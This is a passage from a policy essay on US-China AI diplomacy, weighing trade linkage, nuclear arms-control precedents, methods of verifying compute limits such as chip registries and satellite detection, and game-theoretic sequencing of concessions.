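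What to ask for depends mainly on whether a weaker rival is more willing to accept limits, and the nuclear record on that is mixed. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and Moscow refused. Moscow did sign the hotline agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, nine months after the missile crisis and while it was well behind, the precedent McGuire cites. But it accepted ceilings on its main missiles only in 1972, after it had roughly caught up. So pressure may help to get a crisis channel, which Washington already has on paper, but may well delay a cap. McGuire could reply that Moscow caught up because nobody could cut off its supplies, whereas China still needs American chips. That reply is fair if tighter controls add ten months or more to the American lead, but the evidence for that is thin.

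Washington's concession under this plan would be to limit its own AI while it is far ahead. In September, Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). It is hard to picture an administration that talks like this volunteering to slow down while it is winning.

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will never sign a "pacing" deal, one that slows AI development, if the deal leaves China permanently second. He therefore wants Washington to offer mutual limits and threaten to throttle trade if Beijing declines. The offer is sounder than the threat, because when Washington tried broad economic pressure in the spring of 2025, the rare-earth shortage soon forced it to make concessions of its own.

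### A joint pact against proliferation

Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, comes close to the opposite conclusion. In an April 2026 New York Times essay, summarised in Financial Radars' *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026), he argued that the United States and China were already tied in the AI race, partly because Chinese firms had got round the chip controls by renting foreign data centres. According to The Wire China, he concluded that the two countries should make an agreement on AI safety, as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear weapons.

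His factual premises look weaker now than they did in April. The Institute for Progress estimated that the best Chinese models were still about six and a half months behind, and in November Washington restricted the rentals he described. Also, if the controls had failed, Washington could hardly trade them for a pact, because Beijing would have no reason to make concessions to get them removed.

A pact against proliferation may not require concessions in return. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and neither gave the other something in return for signing. McGuire grants that a biological weapon built with AI by a terrorist group would threaten both the United States and China. He and Mallaby disagree mainly about whether the shared fear is strong enough to act on now. The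 United States could test this without giving up much by asking Beijing for a narrow commitment on such weapons.

### Chips in return for safeguards

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. The rules would require companies to notify their government before the largest training runs, protect their models from theft, report large data centres and share safety tests.

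The argument depends on advanced AI continuing to require huge amounts of compute and on a few suppliers controlling the chips. According to Belfield, each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. He acknowledges that the scheme would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training across many sites made concentrated compute less important.

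The scheme suits a country that wants chips and can't make them, which is only partly true of China. Beijing kept most of the H200s out when Washington offered them with no conditions on AI, so it is unlikely to accept inspections to get them. Delivering the chips also carries a risk. India used a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test, and the main suppliers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response. Chips would likewise stay in the country if the agency later withdrew their certificate, which is another reason to offer rented compute instead.

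In 2024, Sam Winter-Levy interviewed officials, companies and scholars about American AI exports. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy 2024) sorts their views into three groups. Advocates of control would keep the best chips and models among close allies, partly because each new competitor makes it harder for anyone to slow down for testing. Advocates of diffusion would sell widely before rivals fill the market. Advocates of leverage, including people who want international safety standards, would sell in return for concessions.

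He was writing mostly about countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where leverage is easier to use because they make no advanced AI chips and China has few to spare for them. Leverage also requires a seller prepared to refuse the sale. The H200 policy was diffusion plus a tariff, and the November rule on rented compute moved towards control. Neither policy set out what Beijing could do to change it.

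### What Beijing says it wants

In Washington, Xi said that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to develop AI for good and keep it under human control, while Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'*. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". These phrases could cover almost any request a negotiator might make, but they don't commit Beijing to granting any of them.

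Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said the Beijing summit had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue" and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) are more combative. They say Washington asked for the talks because it fears losing the race, and that more curbs will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. The commentators may be posturing, but Beijing's handling of the H200 suggests that officials believe the part about self-sufficiency.

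None of these statements offers a limit on Chinese training in return for chips. Beijing objects to the export controls as unjust. It can't easily offer something for their removal in public, because that would concede that Washington was entitled to something in return.

### Linkage on trial: the Jackson-Vanik amendment

The United States has used trade before to try to change a rival's domestic policy. In August 1972 the Soviet Union began to charge educated emigrants a heavy "diploma tax", which fell mainly on Jews leaving for Israel. That October the two countries signed a trade agreement under which President Nixon would ask Congress to grant Soviet goods most-favoured-nation status, meaning the ordinary, lower tariffs. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to deny those tariffs, and government credits, to communist countries that restricted emigration.

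The proposal had its best effect before it became law. Moscow stopped collecting the tax in the spring of 1973, and Jackson then asked for more. In October 1974 Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, sent him Soviet assurances on emigration, and Jackson told reporters that he expected at least 60,000 visas a year. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, rejected that reading in a private letter, which Moscow published in December, two days before Congress passed the amendment. Congress also capped new government credits at $300 million over four years, far below what Moscow wanted. In January 1975 Moscow cancelled the trade agreement.

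| Year | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union (approximate) | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 13,000 | Relations improving |
| 1973 | 35,000 | Tax suspended, amendment pending |
| 1975 | 13,000 | Amendment in force, trade agreement cancelled |
| 1979 | 51,000 | SALT II signed, still no normal tariffs |
| 1986 | Under 1,000 | Relations poor since the invasion of Afghanistan |
| 1989 | 71,000 | Gorbachev's reforms |

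Emigration followed the general state of US-Soviet relations much more closely than it followed the law. The amendment's defenders point out that it kept a reward available, which President George H. W. Bush granted in December 1990 once Moscow had largely lifted its limits on emigration. The reward may have helped slightly, but it doesn't explain the record emigration of 1979, when Moscow got no tariff relief, or the collapse that followed.

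Romania accepted the same emigration conditions in 1975 because it wanted American trade and some distance from Moscow. China accepted them in 1980, when emigration was hardly an issue between the two countries. But when President Bill Clinton tied China's normal tariffs to human rights in 1993, Beijing conceded little, American companies lobbied against him, and he dropped the condition a year later. Tying trade to other demands has worked best with countries that badly needed the trade or could easily meet the condition, and neither is true of China on AI in 2026.

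Jackson's method partly explains the Soviet failure. Moscow had been willing to let people emigrate quietly, but Jackson turned a private assurance into a public number. He then raised his demand after Moscow conceded, while Congress was shrinking the reward. An American negotiator could repeat all of these errors by announcing a figure for Chinese training runs and then asking for more, when Congress might refuse to relax the chip controls anyway.

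An AI limit does have one advantage over emigration as a demand. Jackson asked Moscow to let people emigrate without offering a similar change in American conduct. A limit on dangerous AI could bind both countries equally, and Xi could present it at home as a rule for great powers rather than a condition for buying chips.

### Four requests, in order of shared interest

| Request | Shared interest | Cost to Washington | Cost to Beijing | What Washington could offer |
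|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of serious incidents | High | Embarrassing disclosures about American companies | Admitting failures to a rival | The same duty |
| Keeping dangerous models from non-state groups | High | Compulsory tests before release | Fewer open models to offer abroad | The same duty |
| Declaring large data centres | Moderate | Some commercial secrets | Revealing its chip stock | Licences for rented compute |
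| Cap on training | Low at present | Slowing down while ahead | A ceiling on catching up | Much more rented compute |

**Incident notice.** Both governments have agreed in principle to tell each other about AI incidents, so Washington should not give up an export control to get that promise. They still need to settle the details. In 1971 Washington and Moscow promised to tell each other at once of any accident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. An AI version needs a trigger as plain as that, such as a model that has escaped its developer's control or broken into systems in the other country. It also needs a named office on each side and a deadline in hours. Each government will be tempted to stay silent about a failure that shows how its models work, and Washington will also have to learn of incidents that mostly happen inside private companies.

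**Keeping dangerous models from non-state groups.** Each government would require developers to test whether a model gives substantial help in making biological weapons or attacking infrastructure. It would stop them from publishing any model that did, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing is a natural start. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI, so this limit would be a larger concession for Beijing than it looks. Washington would have to make testing compulsory, which Trump has so far resisted.

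This request could fail over the word "misuse." Washington may take it to mean Chinese state hacking, since Bessent spoke after Shenzhen of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, while Beijing may take it to mean political speech. A list of forbidden capabilities would avoid that dispute but leave out the two states' hacking of each other. That is a serious omission, though a request that included state hacking would probably fail.

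**Declaring large data centres.** Belfield wants companies to report big sites to their own governments, and Washington and Beijing could exchange those reports. American sites are mostly public knowledge, and satellites can already find many of the Chinese ones. An honest Chinese declaration would still reveal how many smuggled Nvidia chips the country holds and how well Huawei is doing. Moscow was just as reluctant to disclose its missile numbers. The Americans supplied the Soviet figures in the first SALT talks, and Moscow provided its own for SALT II. Since Beijing would reveal more than Washington, it should get something in return. Washington could license a Chinese company to rent compute once Beijing had declared that company's large data centres in China.

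The form of a cap on training runs determines which country it disadvantages. Suppose the largest American run uses 16 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one, in line with the Institute for Progress's estimate of the gap in overall training compute. If each country froze at its present level, China would be locked into second place, a deal Salib says it will refuse. A common ceiling at today's American level would stop the growth of American runs at once, but it would not constrain China until its largest run had doubled four times, which would take three years at one doubling every nine months.

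Beijing would call a shared cap meaningless if the chip controls kept China from ever reaching it. This is the strongest reason to pair the cap with rented compute, which would let Chinese companies approach the cap. It is also why the two governments might disagree for years over where to set it.

A conditional cap would require both countries to give up less now. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, proposes a pact built on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Both countries could keep training until a model showed an agreed danger, such as designing a working pathogen. They would then both stop runs above a set size until they had agreed on safeguards. But the government whose model crossed the line would be the first to know and would have the most to lose by saying so, so the pact would depend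 on verification.

Beijing may well refuse a cap in any form, as McGuire predicts, but it has not yet had to. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. For now, an American negotiator would have to persuade Washington to support a cap before proposing a specific one to Beijing.

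## Choosing limits that can be verified

A government can break a limit on AI in secret. Each side therefore needs some way to inspect the other's AI industry, though neither wants to reveal much. Some limits require far less inspection than others, so negotiators should choose a limit and the method of verifying it at the same time.

### What an inspection gives away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even when both would save money, because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who see enough to prove that a country is keeping a limit may also see enough to help an enemy attack it. If catching a cheat takes deeper inspections than the inspected government can safely allow, the two sides cannot make a deal, even if both want one.

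Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. Saddam Hussein's government destroyed most of its banned weapons that year but never fully proved it, partly because proof would have shown Iran how weak Iraq had become.

An inspector who counts a country's AI chips learns where to aim sabotage and how many smuggled chips the country holds, but watching a training run is worse for that country because the inspector may learn how to repeat it. An inspector could carry a model's weights home on a few hard drives or memorize a cheaper way to train a model, whereas Soviet inspectors could not take a Pershing missile home. Both sides should therefore find it easier to accept limits on the number and location of chips than limits on how developers train their models.

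### How the INF Treaty limited the damage

American negotiators at first wanted the right to inspect almost any Soviet site at short notice. When Moscow looked ready to accept in 1987, American intelligence agencies and arms makers realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same right in the United States, and Washington withdrew the demand.

Under the treaty they signed, each government listed its missile bases, depots and factories, and inspectors could visit only sites on the lists. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year at first and 10 a year by the end. The owner removed the warhead and guidance system from each missile before destroying the rest, so inspectors never examined the most sensitive parts.

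The hardest case was the factory at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Its first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. Up to 30 Americans lived outside the gate and measured the vehicles that came out. They could check only loads big enough to contain a banned missile, and they X-rayed part of the large canisters to tell the two types apart. In March 1990 Soviet officials sent three missiles out unscanned during an argument over the scanner. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a rocket-motor plant in Utah.

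Satellites also helped with verification. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask Soviet crews to open the roofs of SS-25 garages within six hours and leave the launchers in plain view.

AI negotiators could copy the idea of watching the gate by letting inspectors measure the electricity and network traffic that enter a data centre, without seeing any code. The treaty's total ban on intermediate-range missiles will be harder to copy, because neither government will give up its data centres. Under that ban, a single missile was proof of cheating, so nobody had to keep an exact count. The two governments could instead ban large clusters of chips outside declared sites, so that any undeclared cluster would be a violation, whatever it was running.

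### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and divide the work into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and stopping known sites from cheating. They think finding hidden chips will be the first of these to fail as the clusters that matter get smaller. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods as deployable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative.

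A chip registry gives each advanced chip a number when it leaves the factory and records every later owner, which helps detect chips that go missing between the factory and a declared site. Few companies make the key parts, so inspectors could start at a small number of plants. Ansari rates a registry as a near-term option. But a registry provides little information about chips sold before it began, and a smuggler can report a chip as broken and ship it elsewhere.

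A location check can verify roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This can show that a chip sold to Malaysia isn't in Beijing, but not which building it is in. According to Ansari, a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years, and Nvidia's H100 already has hardware that could sign the replies.

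An owner can take the chip offline, but its failure to reply is a warning. A government that has the chip could also try to extract the key and forge replies from anywhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard this as the main security problem. Software checks are feasible in the near term, but checks that could withstand a determined state still need research.

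Each government could declare its large data centres and the chips inside them. A declaration alone proves nothing, but inspectors could check it against what they find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has located only 15 per cent of them in particular buildings. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a government could locate more. Still, up to a few million chips have no publicly known owner.

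**Satellites and power records.** A site with 10,000 H100-class chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one test, software examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Small sites are also hard to identify from power records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as 100 chips.

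The figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding a site of 100,000 chips would be difficult, but they do not rule it out.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and compare what they find with the declaration. Ansari rates on-site inspection as deployable now, and Scher and Thiergart say governments could begin at once. Inspectors can tell that a room holds 5,000 chips but not whether those chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. Existing travel and export rules in both countries would also obstruct their visits.

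**Sampling workloads.** A developer could log every job and save snapshots of each model during training. Inspectors would then rerun some of the jobs on other machines. If the results match, the log is probably accurate. If the logged jobs also account for nearly all the chips' working hours, too few hours remain for a secret training run.

The share of a site's computing that inspectors must account for depends on the limit and the size of the site. Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100-class chips at 35 per cent of their top speed, which is plausible because chips often wait for data. In 90 days it performs about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. A forbidden run of 10^24 operations would take less than 4 per cent of that, so to rule one out, inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the site's work. At a site ten times larger, they would have to account for 99.6 per cent.

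The re-runs also need a data centre that both governments trust with the developer's code, and none exists. Ansari lists this method among those that need research. Software can already distinguish training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy by monitoring chips' use of power, memory and the network. But nobody has tested it systematically against a developer who disguises the training.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors could let chips communicate at full speed within groups of 128 but allow very little data in or out of each group. The chips could then answer questions with an existing model, but they would have too little bandwidth for ordinary training. This method may not last, because developers are learning to train with much less communication. Some have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents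 over the ordinary internet.

Employees can reveal what no camera would show, such as a project's purpose or the existence of a second set of logs. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, and cite strong precedents. Both methods depend on people feeling able to talk. China reportedly requires AI staff to get approval to travel, which would make that harder, so whistleblowers would probably expose more American violations than Chinese ones.

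The readiness ratings below are Ansari's, except those for satellites and whistleblowers.

| Method | Readiness | What the inspected side gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Near-term | The size of its chip stock |
| Location checks | Near-term in software, research for stronger versions | Roughly where each chip is |
| Inspectors at declared sites | Now | Site layouts, chip types, any smuggled chips |
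| Re-running sampled jobs | Needs research | Code and data, unless both sides trust the test site |
| Power records | Now, for large sites | Some industrial data |
| Satellites | Now, for large sites | Little that is not already visible |
| Whistleblowers | Now | Whatever the person knows |

The methods that would replace intrusive inspectors are the least ready. For example, a meter inside the chip could count operations without exposing the code. Ansari reports an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and four more years to get it widely used. If they had started in early 2026, meters would be common sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Until then, governments that want proof will have to allow more access, which Coe and Vaynman would expect them to refuse.

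### What export controls supply, and what they spoil

American export controls have already produced several things that verification needs. Both governments are used to rules that measure chips by TPP, and the January 2026 licence terms for H200-class chips require laboratory tests and customer checks. According to Fenwick's *BIS Opens the Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), cloud companies that receive the chips must also list remote users from China and a few other countries, secure the building that houses them, and confirm that nobody will pass models trained on the chips to users unknown to BIS.

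The November 2026 rule on rented compute goes further. Morrison Foerster notes that it also applies when a data centre changes its use after buying the chips, so a supplier cannot avoid it by finding a Chinese customer later. It also gives chip factories fewer ways to show that an advanced processor is not a restricted AI chip. Officials reviewing licences under the rule will see which foreign data centres serve Chinese companies, and on what scale. A negotiator could use those records to start a registry, if Washington were willing to share some of them and Beijing to believe them.

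The same controls make other parts of verification harder. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China, and the owners have strong reasons not to declare them. Beijing could declare the chips itself, but Washington could then use the declaration to trace the sellers. A written US promise not to use the declaration in prosecutions would help, though American prosecutors would dislike it.

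Controls also push Chinese production into factories that foreigners cannot monitor. A registry depends on the key parts coming from a few companies outside China, and each Huawei chip made entirely in China weakens it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, so the more immediate problem is factories that the Chinese government knows about but US officials cannot enter.

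The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would increase Chinese suspicion. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips before export, and exporters would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place. Officials would also study further features, including ways to alter illegally acquired chips. China's internet regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips when it summoned Nvidia over the H20 that July.

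The bill's supporters have a good case for exports to third countries. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, argues that Washington could allow larger sales to countries such as Malaysia if the chips' locations could be verified. Burga would not offer this to China, because a state could defeat the checks. The Act is therefore useful against smugglers but a poor basis for a treaty. Beijing is more likely to accept a check whose design both governments can examine and that Washington cannot also use to switch off the chip.

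### What a cluster of 12 million TPP can train

The November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, limits computing speed, while most proposed limits count the total operations in a training run. Comparing the two requires assuming how long the run lasts.

TPP is speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers being processed, so dividing 12 million by 16, for 16-bit numbers, gives the speed alone: 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. If the chips run at 35 per cent of their top speed, the total is 7.5 × 10^17 × 7.8 million × 0.35, or about 2 × 10^24 operations. The same cluster would perform twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, so a treaty would have to specify the bit length.

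*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards AI far more capable than people. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-class chips outside a monitored site.

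A cluster at the American threshold would reach the 10^22 line in under 11 hours and break the ban at 10^24 operations in about 44 days. In roughly six months, it could perform as many operations as the training of DeepSeek's R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24. They chose a number as low as 16 chips because a group that size would need almost six years to reach 10^24.

| Limit | Operations | H100-class chips needed to reach it in 90 days |
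|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence agreement, monitoring | 10^22 | 4 |
| Draft superintelligence agreement, ban | 10^24 | 370 |
| *Cluster at the US threshold, for comparison* | 2 × 10^24 | 760 |
| European Union's line for "systemic risk" | 10^25 | 3,700 |
| California's law on frontier AI | 10^26 | 37,000 |
| Highest bans among the eight proposals | 10^27 | 370,000 |

The American threshold is therefore strict by the standards of existing law but loose to people who want to stop frontier training altogether. Its gap as a treaty limit is that it does not limit how long the chips are used. A company that rented 700 chips for four years would stay under it while performing about 3 × 10^25 operations.

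Whether satellites can verify a cap also depends on the number of chips in the table. A hidden site of 10,000 chips is about the smallest that outsiders can expect to spot. Such a site could reach 10^25 operations in a little over a month and 10^26 in about a year. Satellites alone therefore cannot verify a cap much below 10^26, and a lower cap would also need a registry or inspectors.

### Why a compute cap weakens

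A cap on operations limits the computation that goes into a model. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so the models allowed under a fixed cap become more dangerous each year.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Kaplan (2026) wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in ability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that regulators who relied on a 10^26 threshold could miss some strong models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had backed that threshold in California's law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25.

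Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold a year. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one method at several sizes, to estimate how much ability increases with compute, and credited the rest of the improvement to better algorithms and data. Estimates from the three families ranged from no fall at all to fiftyfold a year. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold.

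Suppose a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today is dangerous enough for both governments to want to prevent copies. The table shows how many H100-class chips a developer working in secret would need to train an equally capable model in 90 days.

| Years from now | If the compute needed falls threefold a year | If it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37,000 | 37,000 |
| 1 | 12,000 | 6,200 |
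| 2 | 4,100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,400 | 170 |

The necessary cluster would become too small for satellites to spot after about 14 months at the slower rate and nine months at the faster one. It would fall below the American threshold for rented compute after three and a half years at the slower rate and a little over two years at the faster. At the fastest rate in Ho and colleagues' range, it would fall below that threshold in about a year.

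One reply is that the most dangerous models need more compute than Kaplan's figure suggests. On the LessWrong forum, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the announcement very bad news for agreements based on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov answered that "most" Claude models leaves room for the strongest to have used more, perhaps 3 × 10^26 operations by his guess. That is a fair reading, but tripling the starting figure adds only another seven to twelve months.

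A small developer may not get the full benefit of new methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that efficiency rose almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Methods that help only at large scale accounted for a factor of about 2,700, and the rest for a factor of 2.6. If that pattern holds, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would fall further behind than the table implies. A cap would also slow the discovery of new methods, because developers could not test them at scale. Anthropic's recent experience suggests otherwise, at least below 10^26, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research that finds such methods.

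The two governments could lower the cap on a schedule. To keep up with a sixfold yearly rate, a cap of 10^26 would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 3 × 10^24 after two. But each cut would make hidden violations more worthwhile and harder to find. A falling cap therefore makes sense only if chip tracking improves faster than the cap falls.

### What else the two governments could limit

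Developers have begun to propose measures closer to what a model can do. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, suggested limits based on pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would promise not to train a model below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that the score doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could respect the limit and still make its model much more capable during that stage.

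A treaty on loss would also need each government to test the other's unreleased models. Some chips have a sealed area that runs only code both sides have approved, so the tester would not see the model and the owner could not fake the result. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a state trying to break the seal. Inspectors would also have to check that the tested model was the owner's best, not an older version kept for testing.

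Limits could instead cover what companies do with their compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, which leaves more for serving customers. Companies would log every job by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Unlike a cap on single training runs, this would slow the search for better algorithms.

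Dean and Larsen admit that their basic version would fail against a company determined to cheat, and argue that extra checks could cut the error to about 6 per cent. That would be small for a limit on shares but far too large for catching one secret run, because 6 per cent of the work of 10,000 chips over 90 days is 1.6 × 10^24 operations. The auditor would also need to know which code and data each job used. American companies might share that information with an American auditor, but it is hard to imagine DeepSeek sharing it with a foreign one, or OpenAI with a Chinese one.

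Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests also measuring how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic's own models rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Figures like this could warn both governments that algorithms were about to improve faster, but they depend too much on a company's judgement to serve as a treaty limit yet.

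Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself, since better algorithms would otherwise make the cap ineffective. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for inspectors to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. But this would require the largest concessions from both governments. Washington would have to restrict what scientists may study, and Beijing would have to let foreigners question researchers whom it reportedly bars from traveling without permission.

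The limit negotiators could write soonest is a ban on undeclared clusters above about 10,000 H100-class chips, or 158 million TPP. Satellites can find many of the sites, inspectors can count the chips, and nobody has to reveal how a model works. The ban would not stop a company from training a dangerous model at a declared site, but each government would learn where the other's large clusters are, and any later limit on their use depends on that knowledge.

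## Ordering the exchange step by step

If Beijing declared its large data centres in return for licences to rent American compute, one government would have to act before it knew whether the other would keep its word. Each would do best by holding back while the other delivered. Game theorists have found that a single mistake can ruin an exchange that both sides want.

### Tit for tat and its weakness

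In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player 0. As with the weapons in Schelling's table, each player does better in a single round by defecting, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. The truce has a similar structure if cooperating means imposing no new export controls and defecting means imposing one.

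Players who expect to meet again have more reason to cooperate. In 1978 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, had 15 computer programs play the game repeatedly against each other. The simplest program, tit for tat, won. It cooperates in the opening round and then copies the other player's last move, so it punishes a defection at once and returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does. It won again the next year against a larger field, according to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*.

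Tit for tat cannot recover from a mistake. If two players both use it and one defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, and they go on taking turns defecting. Another accident may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Over a long game, each player therefore defects in about half of all rounds, and the four possible combinations of moves become equally common. The average score is (3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4, or 2.25, which is a quarter less than the 3 points of steady cooperation and the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins. Rare mistakes do the same damage over a longer time. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that the loss appears at arbitrarily low rates of error.

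The remedy is to forgive some defections, but not so many that players gain by cheating. A player who defects once against a cooperator scores 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2 points. If the cooperator then retaliates, the cheat scores 0 instead of 3. If the cooperator retaliates two times in three, the cheat loses 2 points on average, which cancels the gain, so a player can safely forgive about one defection in three. Molander reached that figure first, and the Austrian mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached it again in 1992. Two players who follow this rule usually return to cooperating within about three rounds. If each makes a mistake on one move in a hundred, they still average about 2.97 points a round.

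Forgiveness works best when the other side cannot predict it. A program that retaliated only after two defections in a row would have won Axelrod's first tournament, but it finished twenty-fourth in the second because other entrants had learned to defect every other round. They alternated between 5 and 3 points, an average of 4 per round. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, a paper from 2026, still rates the rule highly when mistakes are common, but its claim that the rule resists exploitation is too strong against a rival that expects it.

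Nowak and Sigmund also found that generous players could not establish cooperation among defectors unless some strict players, as little as 1 per cent of the population, were there to punish the defectors. Generosity suits two governments that already have a truce, but it would have achieved much less in April 2025.

### When an agency makes the mistake

In export controls, the typical mistake is a rule that an agency issues before its leaders have weighed it against a truce. The US guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, issued in May 2025, a day after the Geneva agreement, was probably an example. CSIS reports that China then stopped rare-earth exports entirely, although, judging by customs figures, they seem to have fallen steeply without stopping. Washington responded by cutting off exports of chip-design software and ethane and suspending licences it had already granted for machine tools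 and aviation equipment.

A government can also misread a move that the other side made on purpose. According to CSIS, Washington at least implicitly promised in the June 2025 deal to issue no new export controls on China. Because the promise was unwritten, BIS could see the affiliates rule that September as better enforcement of old controls and Beijing could see it as a broken promise, without either being plainly wrong.

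Chinese experts explain Beijing's restraint after the November 2026 rule on rented compute in two ways. Commerce ministry researcher Zhou Mi's remark about American agencies' "different practices" amounts to treating the rule as a mistake, which is doubtful because the Treasury helped write it. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping the truce alive and preventing the AI dispute from spilling into it. On his account, Beijing saw the rule as deliberate but chose to deal with it separately, and would use its "re-escalation switch" if Washington's next chip move went further.

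If Beijing ignored one chip rule and answered the next, Washington could space its rules out to avoid a response. The forgiving program lost the second tournament because of the same weakness. Beijing has protected itself by not saying what "further" means, but this also makes it more likely that an American agency will cross the line without knowing where it is.

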